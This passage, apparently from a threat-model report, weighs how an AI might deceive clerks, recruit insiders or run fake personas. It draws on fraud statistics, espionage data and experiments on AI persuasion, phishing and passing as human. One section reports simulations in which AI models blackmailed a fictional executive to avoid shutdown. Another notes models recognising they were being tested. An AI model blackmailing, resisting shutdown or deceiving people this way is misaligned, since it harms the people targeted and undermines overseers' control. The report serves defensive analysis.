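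The workers need help inside the United States, because American employers send a laptop to an American address and someone has to receive it, plug it in and keep it running. The best-documented helper is Christina Chapman of Arizona, whom a stranger recruited on LinkedIn in 2020. Over three years she helped workers who used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get jobs at 309 US companies, according to the Justice Department. The jobs brought in over $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. The FBI found more than 90 laptops when it searched her home in October 2023, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

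Chapman's house is a physical example of linkage. Each identity had passed its own checks and the employers were unrelated, but dozens of machines on one set of shelves connected them all. Since then, investigators have looked for the helpers instead of trying to unmask workers one at a time. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states.

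Individual employers have usually detected fake workers by their behaviour rather than by flaws in the persona. KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognise social engineering, hired a North Korean programmer in July 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. He had used an American's stolen identity and an altered photograph. The company discovered him only because his new laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it, and he might have kept the job for years if he had just done the work.

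These workers needed only a small share of employers to hire them. A rejected applicant does the employer no harm, so hardly anyone reports one, and the worker can use the same false identity to apply elsewhere the next day. In the model of approaches to insiders, s / (s + q), the chance q of a damaging report is close to zero until the worker is hired, an advantage few insider attacks have. Once hired, the worker has colleagues, a reputation and some access, and can build on them as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils.

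### How the mass cases do on the three tests

| Case | All contact remote? | No money needed up front? | Deceived person, not malware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | Mostly, though two employees toured the United States in 2014 | No | Yes for the rallies; no detectable effect on votes |
| Net neutrality comments | Yes | No for the industry campaign; apparently yes for the student | Unclear whether any official was deceived |
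| LinkedIn recruiters | For the first approach | No, they paid their sources | Sometimes; others knew |
| North Korean IT workers | For the workers, but helpers received laptops | Very little | Yes for the hiring |

The IT workers are the closest precedent for an AI that can only converse, and a worrying one. Their employers provided the income and the access, and the helper who did the physical work was recruited by message. AI can already do much of the programming and can supply a face for video interviews. It would also need a stolen or invented legal identity and somewhere to receive wages, which it can't supply itself.

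Most employers could also hinder the scheme simply by meeting each new employee in person once. If a company required new hires to collect their laptop from an office and show identification, the operator would have to hire an impostor for each job, which would cost far more than sending out more applications.

### What a fake account costs

Most platforms ask new users for a telephone number and send it a code. Vendors rent out numbers for this purpose. Researchers at the University of Cambridge use the vendors' prices to compile the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records the daily price of verifying an account on more than 500 platforms in almost every country. They described the index in *Science* in December 2025.

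In the year to July 2025, the average verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices partly to expensive SIM cards and to rules that make buyers show identification. Prices on Telegram and WhatsApp rose by 12% and 15% in the month before national elections, which suggests that political operators were buying. Users of those two apps can often see the phone number behind an account, so an operator who wants to pass for a local needs a local number.

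At these prices, verifying 10,000 accounts would cost about $1,000 in Britain, $2,600 in the United States and $49,300 in Japan. The American figure is about a sixth of the $15,000 a month budgeted for generating the personas' text in the example in the section on models. If a platform removed 2% of 10,000 unlinked American accounts each month, verifying their replacements would cost about $52 a month.

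But the index measures only the price of an empty account. The Christian page with 216,000 followers also began as an empty account, and a new 26-cent phone number would not have replaced its audience. When a platform removes a persona, the operator loses its history, its followers and the trust of the people it has talked to. That loss matters little to someone submitting one-off comments to a regulator, but a great deal to someone trying to influence a community. Making phone numbers more expensive would therefore hurt crude campaigns most, because they depend entirely on having many accounts, while an operator who has cultivated a persona for a year can easily afford $5 for a number.

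### Which costs AI removes

Former IRA employees said they earned between 45,000 and 65,000 rubles a month, or about $700 to $1,000, with the English-language writers at the top. If all 400 earned within that range, their wages would have equalled 30–43% of what Project Lakhta spent in 2016. This estimate is rough because the project also employed other people. An English-language writer who met the target of 16 accounts cost about $63 per persona per month. The AI persona in the earlier example costs $1.50, about one-fortieth as much.

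AI also removes much of the need for staff who know foreign languages. The agency tested applicants' English before letting them work on American Facebook users, and paid about twice as much to those who passed. In the opinion piece *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026), a researcher at King's College London, argues that models can now hold political conversations cheaply, around the clock and in any language. He thinks the whole operation could run on one laptop. As far as he knows, no government agency or platform systematically identifies large influence operations that rely heavily on AI. If so, the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

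Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, study how influence operations that use AI might develop in Mali and Ethiopia, where armed conflict, distrust of institutions and active communities abroad already shape online politics. They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale anywhere. They expect mixed teams to come first, with AI supplying volume, translation and consistent personas, and people supplying judgement, credibility, access to platforms and knowledge of local languages and disputes.

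The paper's reasons are strongest for languages in which models have had little text to learn from. The people a persona is trying to influence may recognise it as fake if it makes small mistakes in Bambara or Amharic, or misjudges which grievance matters in which town. The same shortage of text also hampers the systems that platforms use to detect fakes, so it isn't clear whether the shortage helps or hinders fake personas overall. The paper analyses risks and does not test what models can do without local help, and its claim about language is likely to weaken as models improve. Its claim about credibility may hold up longer, because a new persona can't generate the credibility of an influencer whom people have followed for years.

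Online personas also can't directly reach people who don't use the internet. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio is still the most common source of news in the 38 African countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed. But the people who are online include many journalists, civil servants, politicians and teachers, who pass on what they read. A persona campaign could reach people who are offline through them, and radio listeners would hear its claims from a familiar voice, without any of the signs that might have exposed a fake account.

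Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues also warn that journalists, election observers and officials who use social media to gauge public opinion may mistake agreement among fake accounts for what the public thinks. Such a campaign would resemble the net neutrality case more than the Russian one, since it would need to mislead only the few hundred people who interpret public opinion for everyone else. Those people are also best placed to check whether the agreement is real, by asking people who aren't online.

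## Statistics on losses and on time to discovery

Famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones. The Arup employee sent criminals $25.6 million, but the average American complaint about the same kind of fraud in 2025 involved about $123,000. Police forces, professional bodies and social media platforms hold records of thousands of ordinary cases, but these sets of records use different definitions and include only cases that somebody noticed.

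### Business email compromise and mass-contact fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center during 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion. The category closest to the attack on the payments clerk is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague, supplier or other business contact to obtain a payment.

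Investment and romance fraud usually begin with messages to large numbers of people. The romance category also includes fraud by people who pose as a relative in trouble. The table shows reported losses per complaint for all three.

| Type of fraud | Complaints, 2025 | Reported loss, 2025 | Loss per complaint, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |
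| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $115,000 | $137,000 | $119,000 |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $37,000 | $38,000 | $40,000 |

Business email compromise cost about three times as much per complaint as romance fraud. Herley's model would predict this, since an attacker who spends effort on each person needs valuable victims. But investment fraud cost almost as much per complaint as business email compromise in 2025, and more in 2024, so criminals evidently can take six-figure sums without access to a company's bank account.

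Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for $7.2 billion of the losses. According to the FBI, the scammers make first contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app, then move the conversation to a messaging service. Victims often join a group of supposed experts. Fake profits on a fake trading platform encourage them to invest more, and when they try to withdraw their money, the scammers charge them invented taxes and fees. The scammers therefore combine the two strategies. They contact many people with little effort, then work hard on the few who respond, sometimes using several personas on one victim.

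That second stage takes a great deal of labour, much of it from victims of human trafficking whom criminal organisations in Southeast Asia force to run the scams. An AI that can hold long conversations could do this work, so investment fraud may be a better guide than business email compromise to what becomes possible when conversation takes little human labour. Complaints about investment fraud are also growing faster. They rose by 84% between 2023 and 2025, compared with 15% for business email compromise.

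The figures can't show how much of that growth is due to AI. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to AI. In 2025, 22,364 complaints did, with losses of $893 million. Only 135 of them concerned business email compromise, about one in 180 of all complaints in that category. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved, and a clerk who receives a well-written email has even less reason to suspect it. Losses in the 135 complaints averaged $224,000, nearly twice the average for the whole category. AI may make these frauds more lucrative, but a few large losses could produce the same average, and victims may be more likely to mention AI when the fraud involved an elaborate fake video.

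The $3.05 billion also includes losses that involved more than conversation, because the FBI's definition of business email compromise covers cases in which criminals broke into an email account and wrote from it. The published totals don't separate these from cases of pure deception, so an unknown share of the money fails the test about malware. The victims also include individuals, such as home buyers who received false payment instructions.

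Figures from a second agency, the Federal Trade Commission, support the scale of the investment losses. The commission, which collects its own consumer complaints, put them at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The two agencies' totals can't be added, because some victims probably complained to both.

### How often victims get the money back

The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money before the thieves can move it on. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents in which criminals had tried to steal $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. Business email compromise used to make up most of these incidents, but the share of other frauds has grown.

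The earlier model of approaches to insiders assumed an even chance of recalling the payment, which halved the AI's chance of success. The 58% figure suggests that this assumption was reasonable for frauds that victims notice quickly. But the team handled fewer than one in 250 of the year's complaints, presumably those where it still had a chance of catching the money. Cryptocurrency is much harder to recall than a wire transfer. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that most of the money in business email compromise moved by wire transfer, while cryptocurrency was the main channel for investment fraud.

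Attacks on separate insiders can also share traces, in one case a bank account. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received false instructions to send over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI's team had the account frozen and learned that its owner was a victim of another scam, whose operators had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier report, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it.

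The city had no connection with the home buyer and had not itself recognised the fraud. It was protected because both frauds used the same account, a kind of link that usually threatens networks of personas. An AI that deceived a hundred clerks, each with a different story, would face the same problem if it had only a few accounts to receive the money.

### Dishonest employees

The FBI's figures don't include how long frauds went unnoticed. The best source on this covers employees who steal from their employers. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It defines occupational fraud as deliberately misusing an employer's resources or assets for personal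 enrichment.

The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, internal audit. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers, vendors and other outsiders. The median loss was $104,000, but the average was $1.46 million because a few cases were very large. Averages for business email compromise may be misleading for the same reason.

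Seniority made a large difference:

| Position | Median time to detection | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 8 months | $50,000 |
| Manager | 14 months | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 23 months | $475,000 |

The people who can do the most damage also tend to go undetected the longest. Subordinates may be afraid to report them or unable to see what they are doing. An AI choosing among willing insiders would have good reason to prefer senior ones.

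These employees knew they were committing fraud, whereas a deceived clerk does not, which could make the deception either easier or harder to detect. The thieves tried to conceal the fraud in all but 11% of the cases. The clerk has nothing to hide, so a routine check of the accounts, or a supplier asking why it hasn't been paid, may expose the fraud within days. But 84% of the thieves had shown at least one warning sign in their behaviour, and an honest clerk would show none before making the payment. The 12-month median is therefore a poor estimate of how long a deception like the one at Arup would last. It is more relevant to people who knowingly help an AI, such as the recruited allies in Karnofsky's scenario.

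The median fraud lasted 12 months whether one, two, or three or more people took part, but the median loss rose from $55,000 for one perpetrator to $324,000 for three or more. The constant duration is consistent with Grimes's model of leaks, which predicts almost no difference between groups this small. Together, the figures suggest that a few cooperating insiders can defeat checks that would have stopped one person, without being caught noticeably sooner.

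Organisations with a formal channel for reporting suspicions detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Some of that difference is probably due to other precautions, which a company that sets up a hotline is also likely to take. Still, the result is consistent with the importance of tips in detecting fraud, and an employee approached by an impostor could use the same channel to report it.

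### Americans who spied

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Department of Defense, has kept a database of American spies for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 people. Most had been convicted of espionage or a related crime, but the database also includes people who defected, died before trial or received immunity, if there was clear evidence against them. It covers leaks to the press and illegal exports as well as passing secrets to foreign governments.

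Of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, 60% volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. The other 40% were recruited, two-fifths of them by family or friends. Foreign intelligence services therefore recruited about 16 of the 67, or roughly one in four.

This shows that many insiders come forward without being asked. It doesn't show that approaches by intelligence services usually fail, because nobody knows how many people they approached. The side that receives a volunteer's offer doesn't risk being reported, unless the volunteer is a decoy. An AI working in secret has no equivalent of an embassy for volunteers to contact, so it would have to recruit people itself or operate openly enough for sympathisers to find it, as Dassanayake and colleagues fear might happen inside AI companies.

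Money was a motive for 28% of the recent group, down from 45% among people who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties, the second most common motive, applied to 22%. In the recent group, 68% received no payment, though some of them had presumably hoped for money and were caught first. The figures still suggest that an AI without funds could find some insiders who would help for other reasons.

The time spies went undiscovered varies so widely that a typical figure would mean little. The authorities stopped about a quarter of the recent group before they had passed on anything, while John Walker, a US Navy radioman, spied for about 20 years before his arrest in 1985. The statistics also change as old cases surface. PERSEREC added 36 people to the database after its 2008 report, and Herbig notes that some of them had begun spying earlier but were discovered only after that report.

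### Fake accounts that platforms remove

The largest numbers on mass impersonation come from the platforms themselves. Several regularly publish how many fake accounts they have removed and what share they found before any user reported them, but these two figures are of little use for judging how well platforms detect sophisticated personas. Facebook, for example, reported that it disabled about 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019 and found 99.8% of them before users did.

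Facebook had about 2.4 billion monthly users at the time. If most of the disabled accounts had been active for long, they would have made up a huge part of the site, so Facebook must have caught the great majority at or soon after registration. These were mostly crude accounts created in bulk by software. Personas with a year of history and real friends are different, but the total counts both kinds together.

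The 99.8% is also a share of only the fake accounts that Facebook caught. Facebook estimated that 5% of its monthly active accounts were still fake, which would be roughly 120 million. The share found before a user report would have been the same if none of those had ever been discovered. It can even rise when fakes become more convincing, because users then report fewer of them.

Counts of coordinated networks are more relevant, since a platform has to establish that the accounts worked together, but they are tiny by comparison. The 470 Facebook accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency would make no visible difference to a total of 2.2 billion, and they stayed up for years. Such counts can also be wrong. Twitter's count of Russian accounts included some that were probably Venezuelan. A platform that announces more networks this year than last may have faced more of them, looked harder,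 or changed its definition.

### Cases that never reach the records

All these sources leave out deceptions that nobody discovered, so they understate the time to discovery. Of the fraud examiners' cases, 56% came to light within 12 months and 78% within two years. If these represented only 60% of all such frauds and nobody ever discovered the other 40%, half of all frauds would have come to light only when 83% of the discoverable ones had, which takes between two and three years. The true median would then be at least twice the published one. If victims discovered fewer than half of all frauds, there would be no median time to discovery.

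Nobody knows what share of fraud victims are unaware of the fraud while it is happening, but many clearly are. In 2025 the FBI used complaint data to identify and contact 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. About 78% did not know they were being defrauded. Investigators selected people they could still warn, so the figure doesn't apply to all victims. Most would presumably have found out when they tried to withdraw their money. When a fake persona is used to influence someone's opinion, there need not be any similar point at which the person finds out.

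Victims referred only 54% of the cases in the ACFE study to law enforcement, and 35% of the organisations that didn't refer a case cited fear of bad publicity. The study includes only cases serious enough for someone to bring in a fraud examiner, and the association acknowledges that its data don't represent all occupational fraud.

The other large gap in the statistics is failed approaches, because a clerk who deletes a suspicious message usually isn't counted. Without those failures, losses per complaint can't be used to tell which strategy earns more per attempt. Suppose a fraudster who targets companies succeeds once in 100 approaches, one who sends investment messages succeeds once in 10,000, and both take about $120,000 from each victim. The first would earn $1,200 per approach and the second $12. The FBI's figures are consistent with these success rates, but also with the reverse.

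### Which comparisons hold up

Reported losses are useful as minimums. Assuming most of the claims were genuine, Americans and others who complained to the FBI lost at least $3 billion in 2025 to fraud that targets people who make payments, and several times that to fraud that starts with mass contact. Underreporting could reverse the order only if victims of investment fraud reported a share of their losses nearly three times as large as victims of business email compromise did. That is possible, since companies worry about their reputations, but individuals feel embarrassed too. The claim that targeting a few insiders brings in more per victim is weaker, because it is true compared with romance fraud but not with investment fraud.

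Comparisons within a single set of records are safer than comparisons between sets, because the same gaps affect both sides, though not always equally. Executives probably do get away with fraud for longer than junior staff. The real difference may be larger than the recorded one, because an executive is better placed to prevent an investigation from starting.

These figures can't be used to compare detection rates for the two strategies, or to conclude that personas are easier to catch than insiders, because neither is a share of all attempts. The fraud examiners' figure of 12 months measures how long it took to find frauds that were eventually found. The platforms' figure of 99.8% is based on who noticed an account first, among the accounts they removed.

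Organisations could measure part of that denominator themselves. A company could record every suspicious approach its staff refused and test how many staff reported a simulated one. It could then estimate its own values of s, the chance that an approach succeeds, and q, the chance that it leads to a report. A platform could have researchers run a known number of harmless test personas, then count how many it caught and how soon.

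## Experiments on AI persuading or deceiving one person

Records of fraud leave out the people who refused. In an experiment, researchers count everyone they approached, and can compare an AI with a human or with a control group. But they can only ask people to do things that won't seriously harm them. The experiments below measured changes in opinion, small payments and clicks on links in emails. In the tests where an AI threatened somebody, the victim was fictional.

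### Opinions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models from four developers against skilled human persuaders. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, is the revised version of one mentioned earlier. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical subject.

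The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. As a group they chose the proposals they expected to argue best. They had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 19 opponents were canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them, in points on the 100-point scale.

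| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best online workers from a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

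The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI posing as a colleague in a live chat would also have to write at human length and speed, because nobody types 300 words in a second. It wouldn't have to by email, since the recipient can't see how long a message took to write. In chat, then, a convincing persona is probably about as persuasive as a champion debater, which few clerks have ever had to resist.

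Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. But those claims were about national policy. A payments clerk knows the company's suppliers and procedures, so an impostor would have to limit false claims to matters the clerk can't easily check.

When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decay matters to anyone trying to change what a community believes, but hardly to a fraudster, who needs the clerk to believe the story only until the payment goes through.

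### Small payments

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked by text to an AI, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or, in the control group, to an AI that discussed something else. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

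The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, but the difference was about 15 pence per person. Most of it came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

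Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to test whether an AI with a hidden goal could influence people's choices. A third of the participants read cards that argued for one side of a choice. The others discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly trying to steer them. With half of this second group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. With the other half, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

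The results depended heavily on the subject:

- In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a small bonus on their decision. Both versions of the AI reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, and more people staked their bonus after talking to either.
- In the public policy studies, both versions changed more opinions than the cards and made people more willing to sign a petition. They had no detectable effect on donations.
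- In the health studies, which were about invented food supplements, neither version had a detectable effect on what people did. Only the version told to manipulate reversed more preferences than the cards.

The finance result is the closest of the three to the clerk's situation, but the two are still very different. The bonus was about a dollar, and the researchers said the stake might double, stay the same or halve. Many people would accept that bet without any manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the AI's advantage may have come from conversation being more engaging than cards.

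They also counted manipulative tactics in the public policy conversations. These appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other, yet the two models changed about as many minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. That doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, because the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. If calm, selective argument works as well as manipulative tactics, scanning messages for emotional pressure will miss an AI that persuades that way.

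Google DeepMind (2026) uses these studies as the basis for testing its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for harmful manipulation. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas where future models may pose severe risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The tests use paid volunteers who talk to one AI for a single session, so passing them would be weak evidence that a model couldn't deceive a clerk over several weeks.

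### Clicks on deceptive emails

Phishing means sending a message under a false identity to get the recipient to follow a link, open a file or reveal a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient. Trials usually end when the recipient clicks the link, which makes them safe to run and their results easy to count.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), a trial with 112 participants, people who followed a set of psychological rules wrote much more effective phishing emails than GPT-4 did. Fredrik Heiding worked on that trial and was lead author of a second one, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). It tested a tool that researched each recipient online, wrote the email and sent it without human help. The third trial in the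 table, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), was much larger, sending emails to 7,741 people as part of a university's phishing awareness training.

| Trial | People | Clicked on generic emails | Clicked on AI's emails | Clicked on human experts' or hand-tailored emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
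| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

Heiding's second trial is the usual source for the claim that AI now matches human experts at phishing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published it in a journal in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. The journal paper has the same 101 participants and click rates as the earlier paper, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

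Each of the trial's four groups contained only about 25 people, so the margin of error on the difference between the AI and the experts is about 27 percentage points in either direction. One could have been far better than the other without the trial detecting it. The gap between either of them and the generic email is too large to be chance.

The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the AI wrote a separate email to each person while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. It therefore doesn't show how the AI would have done against an expert who studied one recipient at a time. Letting a person check and edit the AI's work raised the click rate only to 56%, which suggests that the AI needed little help.

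Participants had signed up through flyers and university mailing lists for a $5 gift card, and had supplied their university and field of study. The researchers told them to expect marketing emails based on their background. Such people are more willing than most to open a message from a stranger that mentions their work. This probably explains much of the difference between 54% and the 10% that Czybik and colleagues recorded, since their system started with only an email address.

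In the larger study, hand-tailored emails did more than twice as well as the AI's. Czybik and colleagues ran open models on their own computers and did little to optimise them, so they regard 10% as a conservative estimate. A stronger model might have closed some of the gap. They also cite a trial with 36,699 recipients in organisations of different sizes, where AI-written emails got click rates above 30% without any personalisation, particularly in smaller companies. Click rates evidently depend at least as much on the organisation and the kind of message as on whether a person or an AI wrote it.

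Heiding's second trial and the larger study agree better on cost. Including the research on the recipient, the AI's emails cost about 4 cents each in Heiding's trial and about 3 cents in the larger study. When Heiding and his colleagues did the same work by hand for four people, they spent about 34 minutes per person, or roughly $4 at the American minimum wage. At the larger study's click rates, a click would cost about $17 by hand and 30 cents with AI.

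At those prices, a spammer who tailored messages at all would use the AI. But three cents is about a thousand times what tailoring could have been worth in the spam campaign that Herley described, so bulk spam with such low returns would remain generic. An attacker targeting only 20 clerks who can release large payments should prefer whichever method works more often, which in the larger study was still a skilled person writing by hand.

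Czybik and colleagues also found that people with a low or medium amount of public information were the most likely to click, even though a longer public record gives an AI more to work with. If the pattern holds in companies, an executive with a prominent public profile may be harder to deceive than a clerk whose job title appears on one web page. The study can't show whether prominent people are more cautious or receive more such emails.

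AI can also help defend against phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious emails were, and it detected 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. If a filter stopped that share before delivery, and half the recipients of the rest clicked, fewer than 2% of the people targeted would click. The model raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which no company would tolerate for long. Attackers would also adapt to the filter.

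Such results support limiting the damage one mistake can do. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where two of the larger study's researchers work, advises organisations to plan as if personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

### Threats against a fictional executive

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues published simulations in which AI models from several developers worked for fictional companies. In the best-known one, a model managing a company's email learned from messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his mind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later reported in *Teaching Claude why* that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

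The set-up was contrived, because the model learned of the secret and the plan to shut it down at the same time and had few other ways to keep itself running. The 96% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model with ordinary choices would threaten someone. But the result does show that the safety training of the time had not ruled out blackmail, even when nobody had asked for it.

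Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test. But when it released Haiku 4.5, the company didn't trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind, because the model often remarked that it was being tested. Willison quotes this explanation from the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model.

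Training can also improve a model's test score without improving its behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed anyone in the test after training on similar artificial scenarios, but Anthropic found it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios. Other training methods generalised better, especially ones that taught models to reason about why an action is wrong. Anthropic still says its checks can't rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

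*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on models from several companies. The models either refused or seemed to be refusing when they reached the output length limit. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. The original scenario has been public and much discussed since 2025, so a model may have learned about it in training.

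All these experiments tested whether a model would make a threat, but they couldn't test whether the threat would work because the executive existed only in the emails. A real executive could call a lawyer, tell his wife, or have the system shut down that afternoon.

A target of blackmail knows at once that there is something to report, whereas a deceived clerk doesn't. But reporting the threat may mean revealing the secret, and some people would do a great deal to avoid that. An attacker can't easily tell in advance who will give in and who will go straight to the police. Companies can make reporting more likely by letting employees report a threat without disclosing what it is about.

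### A rule the employee must answer for

None of these experiments tested whether an AI can get a trained professional to break a rule at personal risk, which the insider strategy often requires. For example, a clerk who pays a false invoice without making the required call-back may believe the invoice is genuine, but knows that they skipped the call and will be blamed if something is wrong.

Clicking a link is a poor proxy for that decision. It takes a second, breaks no rule in most workplaces, and feels harmless. Someone who clicks may close the page a moment later, and a fraudster who wants a payment still has several steps to go. Suppose 10% of clerks click, 20% of those continue the conversation, and 10% of those agree to skip the call-back. Then only 0.2% of all the clerks do what the attacker wants.

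That difference greatly changes the results of the model of insider approaches. If 10% of approaches lead to a report, using the click rate as the chance of success gives the AI an even chance of succeeding before anyone reports it. Using 0.2% instead lowers that to about 2%. The figures for the later steps are invented, but real ones must exist, and click trials don't measure them.

Donations have a different weakness. The participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just received, to a well-known charity that many presumably already approved of, and nobody would discipline them for it. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donation as low-stakes and say that the results may differ for larger decisions. Their participants had also agreed to talk, whereas a clerk can stop replying, ask a colleague, or say that company policy doesn't allow it.

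The experiments could also underestimate the danger. Most gave the AI a single email or one short conversation, while the attackers in the Drift case spent six months gaining trust. No experiment put the participant among several personas or in a fake video meeting with colleagues. A clerk is used to following instructions from senior staff, while a volunteer in a study has no such reason to comply. Someone who can resist a champion debater on tax policy might still have made the 15 transfers that Arup's employee made for people he took to be his superiors.

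An employer could test this more directly by having an AI pose as a supplier or an executive and ask clerks to skip the call-back before making a payment to an account the employer controls. Another group of clerks would get the same request from a human. The researchers would record who complied, who reported the request and how quickly, and would promise in advance that nobody would be punished. Unlike participants in the existing experiments, the clerks would believe the risk was real while they were deciding. The test would cause some distress and need careful review, although the university in the larger phishing study did agree to have its own members deceived.

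The number of people needed is a harder problem to solve. If an AI failed with all of 300 clerks, its true success rate could still be 1%, which may be enough when one payment is worth millions. Telling a 2% success rate from a 1% rate would take about 2,300 clerks in each group by the usual statistical standards. Few companies have that many people who can release a large payment, so researchers would need to run the trial at many companies, and finish before clerks at the first could warn those at the others.

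## Experiments on AI personas and persuasion in large numbers

Unlike an AI that targets a payments clerk and has to succeed in one conversation, an AI that runs thousands of personas can fail in most of its conversations. But its personas have to pass as human, change some minds, avoid removal from communities that don't want them, and look like many independent people. The best-known experiments mostly tested these abilities one at a time, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

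### Passing as human

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 testing a machine by seeing whether people who talk to it by text can tell it from a person. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each participant talk for five minutes to either a person or a machine and then say which it was. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time.

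Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a harder version of the test. Each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and had to pick the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games with 284 participants, who were students and online workers. Interrogators who couldn't tell the difference would have picked the machine half the time.

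| System | Instructed to play a persona? | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

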